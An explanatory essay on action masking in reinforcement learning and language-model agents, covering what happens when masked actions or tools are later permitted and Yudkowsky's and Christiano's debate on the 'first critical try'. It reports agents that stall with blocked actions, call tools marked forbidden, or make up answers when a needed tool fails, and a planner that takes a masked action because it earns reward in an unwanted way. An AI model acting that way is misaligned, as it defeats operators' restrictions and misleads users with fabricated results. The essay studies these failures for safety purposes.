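| Penalized by 3 points | 2 − 3 = −1 | −10 | 0.0045% | 22,000 |

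With a mask, the two allowed logits settle at +2.5 and −2.5 while the forbidden one stays near 0. The row for absence applies when the operator adds a new output to the network and sets its weights to zero. Huang and Ontañón mention an example of absence in which the designers of a Minecraft training environment removed "sneak" because it was not useful. If a network has a fixed list of outputs and small initial weights, leaving an action out has nearly the same result as always masking it.

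The µRTS results on the 4 × 4 map show the same ranking. Agents that lost a mask made by far the most invalid choices, and agents that had received a small penalty for such choices made the fewest. The invalid actions never became valid in these experiments. The ranking is also relevant to actions that become valid later, because a frozen policy given the same input makes the same first choice whether or not the action now works.

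Only the penalty lets the agent learn what the action does. If the forbidden action lost 2 points instead of earning 2, the first three rows of the table would not change, but the penalized policy would avoid the action even more strongly. However, the penalty may be too small. With a penalty of 0.5 instead of 3, the forbidden action would still earn a net 1.5 points, and the agent would take it 92% of the time during training.

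An agent can learn to choose a blocked action in bad situations because doing so wastes a step. The advantage of a wasted step is −(1 − γ)V(s), which is positive where V(s) is negative. For example, if the game waits for the agent to move and every allowed move leads to a loss, choosing the blocked action postpones the loss, so training raises its logit. When the operator later permits the action, the agent will often choose it in the worst situations, although it learned to use it only for stalling.

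### Noise, carried-over value or judgement

The probability left on a forbidden action could be noise from initialization, a value carried over from other states, or the agent's evaluation of the new option. These explanations lead to different predictions about which actions the agent will take.

In a network trained from scratch, a policy's preference for an always-masked action is best explained as noise. The initial weights for all such actions are drawn from the same distribution, and training doesn't update them. Averaged over many training runs, the policy is therefore as likely to pick a harmful one as a useful one. A single run may favor one of them, but that preference comes from the random draw and is unrelated to what the action does.

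When the mask allowed an action in some states, as with "descend", the probability that the policy still gives it in forbidden states reflects the value it learned in the allowed ones. Carr and colleagues, making a different point, give the example of switching on a light, which is useful and safe in most situations but not during a gas leak. If a mask blocks the switch only during leaks, the agent learns from all the other situations that the switch is worth using. Once the mask is removed, the agent will probably use the switch during a leak too, unless its features clearly separate leaks from ordinary darkness.

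An agent that plans can judge an action it has never taken. Suppose a chess program knows the exact rules, has trained only on games without castling, and is then allowed to castle. Its search can work out the position after castling and score it with a value estimate learned from other games. The program then castles because doing so helps it win, a goal it learned without castling. MuZero, which has no exact rules, would also have to predict the resulting position.

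Whether an agent can evaluate a forbidden action matters most when the mask blocked that action because it earns reward in an unwanted way. A policy whose preference for the action is only noise picks it at some arbitrary rate, while a planner with an accurate model picks it because it earns reward.

One way to tell judgement from noise and carried-over value is to change only what the agent is told about the new action. The agent's behaviour should change with the description if it comes from judgement, but only weakly if it comes from noise or carried-over value. This test can be run on language models because their tools come with written descriptions.

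Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, ran several tests of this kind on a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained one version to imitate correct examples and another by reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers and correct format. In one test, a tool that had multiplied a number by 0.5 during training now multiplied it by 0.1, and its description gave the new factor. The reinforcement-learning version followed the new description more often, while the imitation version tended to use the old factor. In another test, a familiar tool kept its name but was now marked as forbidden in its description. The imitation version often called it anyway, and the reinforcement-learning version did so less.

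Lv and colleagues also added a tool at test time that did the work of a whole chain of tools from training. The reinforcement-learning version solved tasks with the shortest chains, so it evidently adopted the new tool. Its rewards had not favored short chains, so it plausibly chose the tool based on its description. But when the new documentation reversed the order in which two tools had to run, both versions did much worse and often kept to the order from training.

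Goals learned in other situations can also mislead the agent. When a necessary tool failed and had no substitute, the version trained with reinforcement learning usually recognized the failure and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues suggest that it had learned to finish every task because every training task had a solution. The agent could always decline to answer, but its training had given it no reason to do so.

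### Token masks in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a softmax over its whole vocabulary. Constrained decoding makes the output follow a grammar, such as the syntax of a data format, by masking every token that would break it. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) defines a mask for this purpose that is the same operation as an invalid-action mask.

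The product of permitted shares from the logging formula also measures how much the model depends on the grammar to write the correct answer. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) multiplies the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step along that answer. If the product is 0.25, the grammar makes the correct answer four times as likely.

Pretraining gives a language model strong preferences among all its tokens before reinforcement learning begins, whereas a small policy network starts with a forbidden logit near 0. Suppose a language model gives a token barred by a grammar mask a logit of 5 and two permitted tokens 2 and 1. Without the mask, it would write the barred token 94% of the time. Training under the mask then raises the better permitted token to 4 and lowers the other to −1, so the model chooses the better token 99% of the time while the mask is on. If the mask is then removed,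 the model writes the barred token 73% of the time, or every time if it always takes the top-scored token.

Very few tokens are always masked, because a token that the grammar forbids inside a data field is usually allowed elsewhere. A masked token's logit therefore reflects both the pretrained model's preference and any effects of training that carry over from positions where the token is allowed.

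*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari et al., 2026) trained three Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, under such masks to translate English into sign-language notation, classify scientific abstracts, and find names in text. For each input, the model generates three sampled outputs and one found by a wider search, all under the grammar. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output by how likely it is given the input and by how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Each output's advantage is its score minus the average score of the other three.

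The update uses probabilities computed without the grammar, so barred tokens do get a gradient, as in the naive masking that Huang and Ontañón tested. The loss also includes a term, with coefficient β, that compares the trained model's log-probability with the frozen model's. Taking the loss as printed and treating the logits as directly adjustable, an output with advantage A changes the logit of a barred token v along its path by an amount proportional to

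(β − A) · π(v)

Training pushes barred tokens down along outputs whose advantage over the others exceeds β, and up along the rest. At the first token, all four outputs share the same starting point and their advantages sum to zero, so the advantage terms cancel and leave only an upward push of β · π(v). Tuccio and colleagues intend the β term to keep the model close to the frozen one, but the frozen model's log-probability is a constant in that formula and drops out of the gradient. An implementation that put the β term into the reward would behave differently.

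The method improved on the original model under the same grammar by 9.8 points on average. On the sign-language task, the smallest model's score rose from 0.342 to 0.570. Tuccio and colleagues kept the grammar on during both training and testing, so these gains don't show what the models would write without it. They note that changing the grammar would require retraining. They also argue that an earlier method, which rewards outputs for fitting a required format, gives a weak signal when most outputs are invalid. That method is closer to a penalty, so by the earlier argument it should leave a model less dependent on the grammar.

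### Tools withheld in training and granted later

A tool is usually unavailable to a language-model agent because the instructions don't list it, which is normal in training. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one model's tool-use tasks involved 1,107 different tools, but a single task offered only 61.9 on average, so the average tool was missing from about 94% of tasks. An agent trained this way has often encountered tools it had not used before. A survey, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), explains that using an unfamiliar tool depends on understanding its documentation instead of remembering past calls.

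If a tool's description stays in the prompt and a token mask blocks the call, the model reads about a tool it cannot use during training. If the tool is left out, its description first appears in the model's prompt when the tool is permitted. The training logs then contain no prompts with the description, but an operator can insert it into old prompts and compute the probability of a call.

In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents with one set of tools and gave them others only at evaluation. They used AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, and two versions of the Qwen3.5 model. The "GRPO" rows are agents trained by an ordinary policy-gradient method that compares several attempts at the same task. MatchTIR also rewards each tool call for matching a known correct solution. ToolCompass adds a loss that gives similar internal representations to tools with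 the same function, such as searching for products in one app and for songs in another.

| Model and training | Success, tasks with familiar tools | Success, tasks needing a new tool |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, GRPO | 58.3% | 56.8% |
| 4B, MatchTIR | 69.1% | 54.0% |
| 4B, ToolCompass | 70.6% | 64.8% |
| 9B, GRPO | 70.8% | 61.2% |
| 9B, MatchTIR | 75.6% | 58.3% |
| 9B, ToolCompass | 78.2% | 70.0% |

The agents clearly could use tools that they had never called in training. It is harder to tell how much withholding those tools hurt their performance. The 9B agent trained with GRPO did about 10 points worse on tasks that needed a new tool, but those tasks may be harder. Four large models that had not gone through this training, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also did 3 to 15 points worse on them. On a second benchmark, FTRL, the GRPO agents scored higher on the new-tool tasks, but there were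 only 32 of them. A fair comparison would require training the same model with the withheld tools included.

MatchTIR's results resemble the predicted effect of a penalty, in which an agent that has learned not to deviate tries fewer unfamiliar actions, including ones it needs. Rewarding agreement with known solutions improved performance with familiar tools and slightly reduced it with new ones. On the new-tool tasks, the MatchTIR agent made about 21 calls per task, of which 4 were useful trials, compared with 32 and 10 for GRPO.

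ToolCompass supports the idea that value carries over. After GRPO, the agent's representations grouped calls by app more than by function, and the 9B agent tried unrelated tools before finding the right one. Reorganizing the representations by function raised success with new tools by 8 to 9 points. Success with familiar tools also rose, by 7 to 12 points, so the change helped in general, and any effect specific to new tools is hard to isolate.

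Searches for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that isolates the lasting effect of masking on a language model. Tuccio and colleagues mask tokens but never lift the mask. Fang and colleagues and Lv and colleagues introduce new tools at test time, but neither group compares training the same model with a tool masked and with that tool usable. Without that comparison, the effect of the mask cannot be separated from the pretrained model's ability to read tool descriptions.

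### The argument from the first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more general argument about restricted testing in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again, but if an AI system can kill its operators, a serious failure leaves nobody to try again. He argues that the methods therefore have to work on the "first critical try". Training and testing under safe conditions help only if the results carry over to the dangerous conditions that were excluded. He writes that people could solve the problem with 100 years and unlimited retries.

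An always-masked logit is an extreme case of this argument. Tests under safe conditions usually give some evidence about dangerous ones, but the masked policy's behavior gives none about that logit. An operator may still have other evidence, because the logit can be read. The essay also argues that people don't understand the inner workings of powerful systems well enough to check them, and being able to read one logit doesn't answer that. A policy with 43 actions has one logit for "descend", but a newly possible plan in a language model may run to thousands of tokens, and no single logit represents it.

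Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that people must get alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers intend) right on the first critical try. He rejects the claim that nobody can learn about it from experiments and failures before then, and says that Yudkowsky often moves from the first claim to the second. He agrees that the problem would be incredibly hard without such experiments. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* is mostly critical of this reply, though it doesn't side with Yudkowsky on every point.

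The critical try is the first time the agent is allowed to take a harmful, previously forbidden action for real. Earlier experiments could permit harmless actions that the mask had also always blocked. How much can be learned from these experiments depends on why the policy still gives blocked actions some probability once the mask is removed.

If the dangerous action's logit is noise, releasing ten harmless actions shows roughly how large such logits get in that network, because their weights came from the same random distribution. If the logit's value carried over from states where the mask allowed the action, a harmless action is a good stand-in only if it was about as valuable where it was allowed, and if the network represents its allowed and forbidden states about as similarly as it does the dangerous action's.

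If the agent judges newly permitted actions by how well they serve its goals, testing it with harmless actions may not predict how it will treat dangerous ones. An agent that ignores ten useless actions may still take an eleventh that would earn a large reward. A better test would offer a harmless action that earns as much reward as the dangerous one would.
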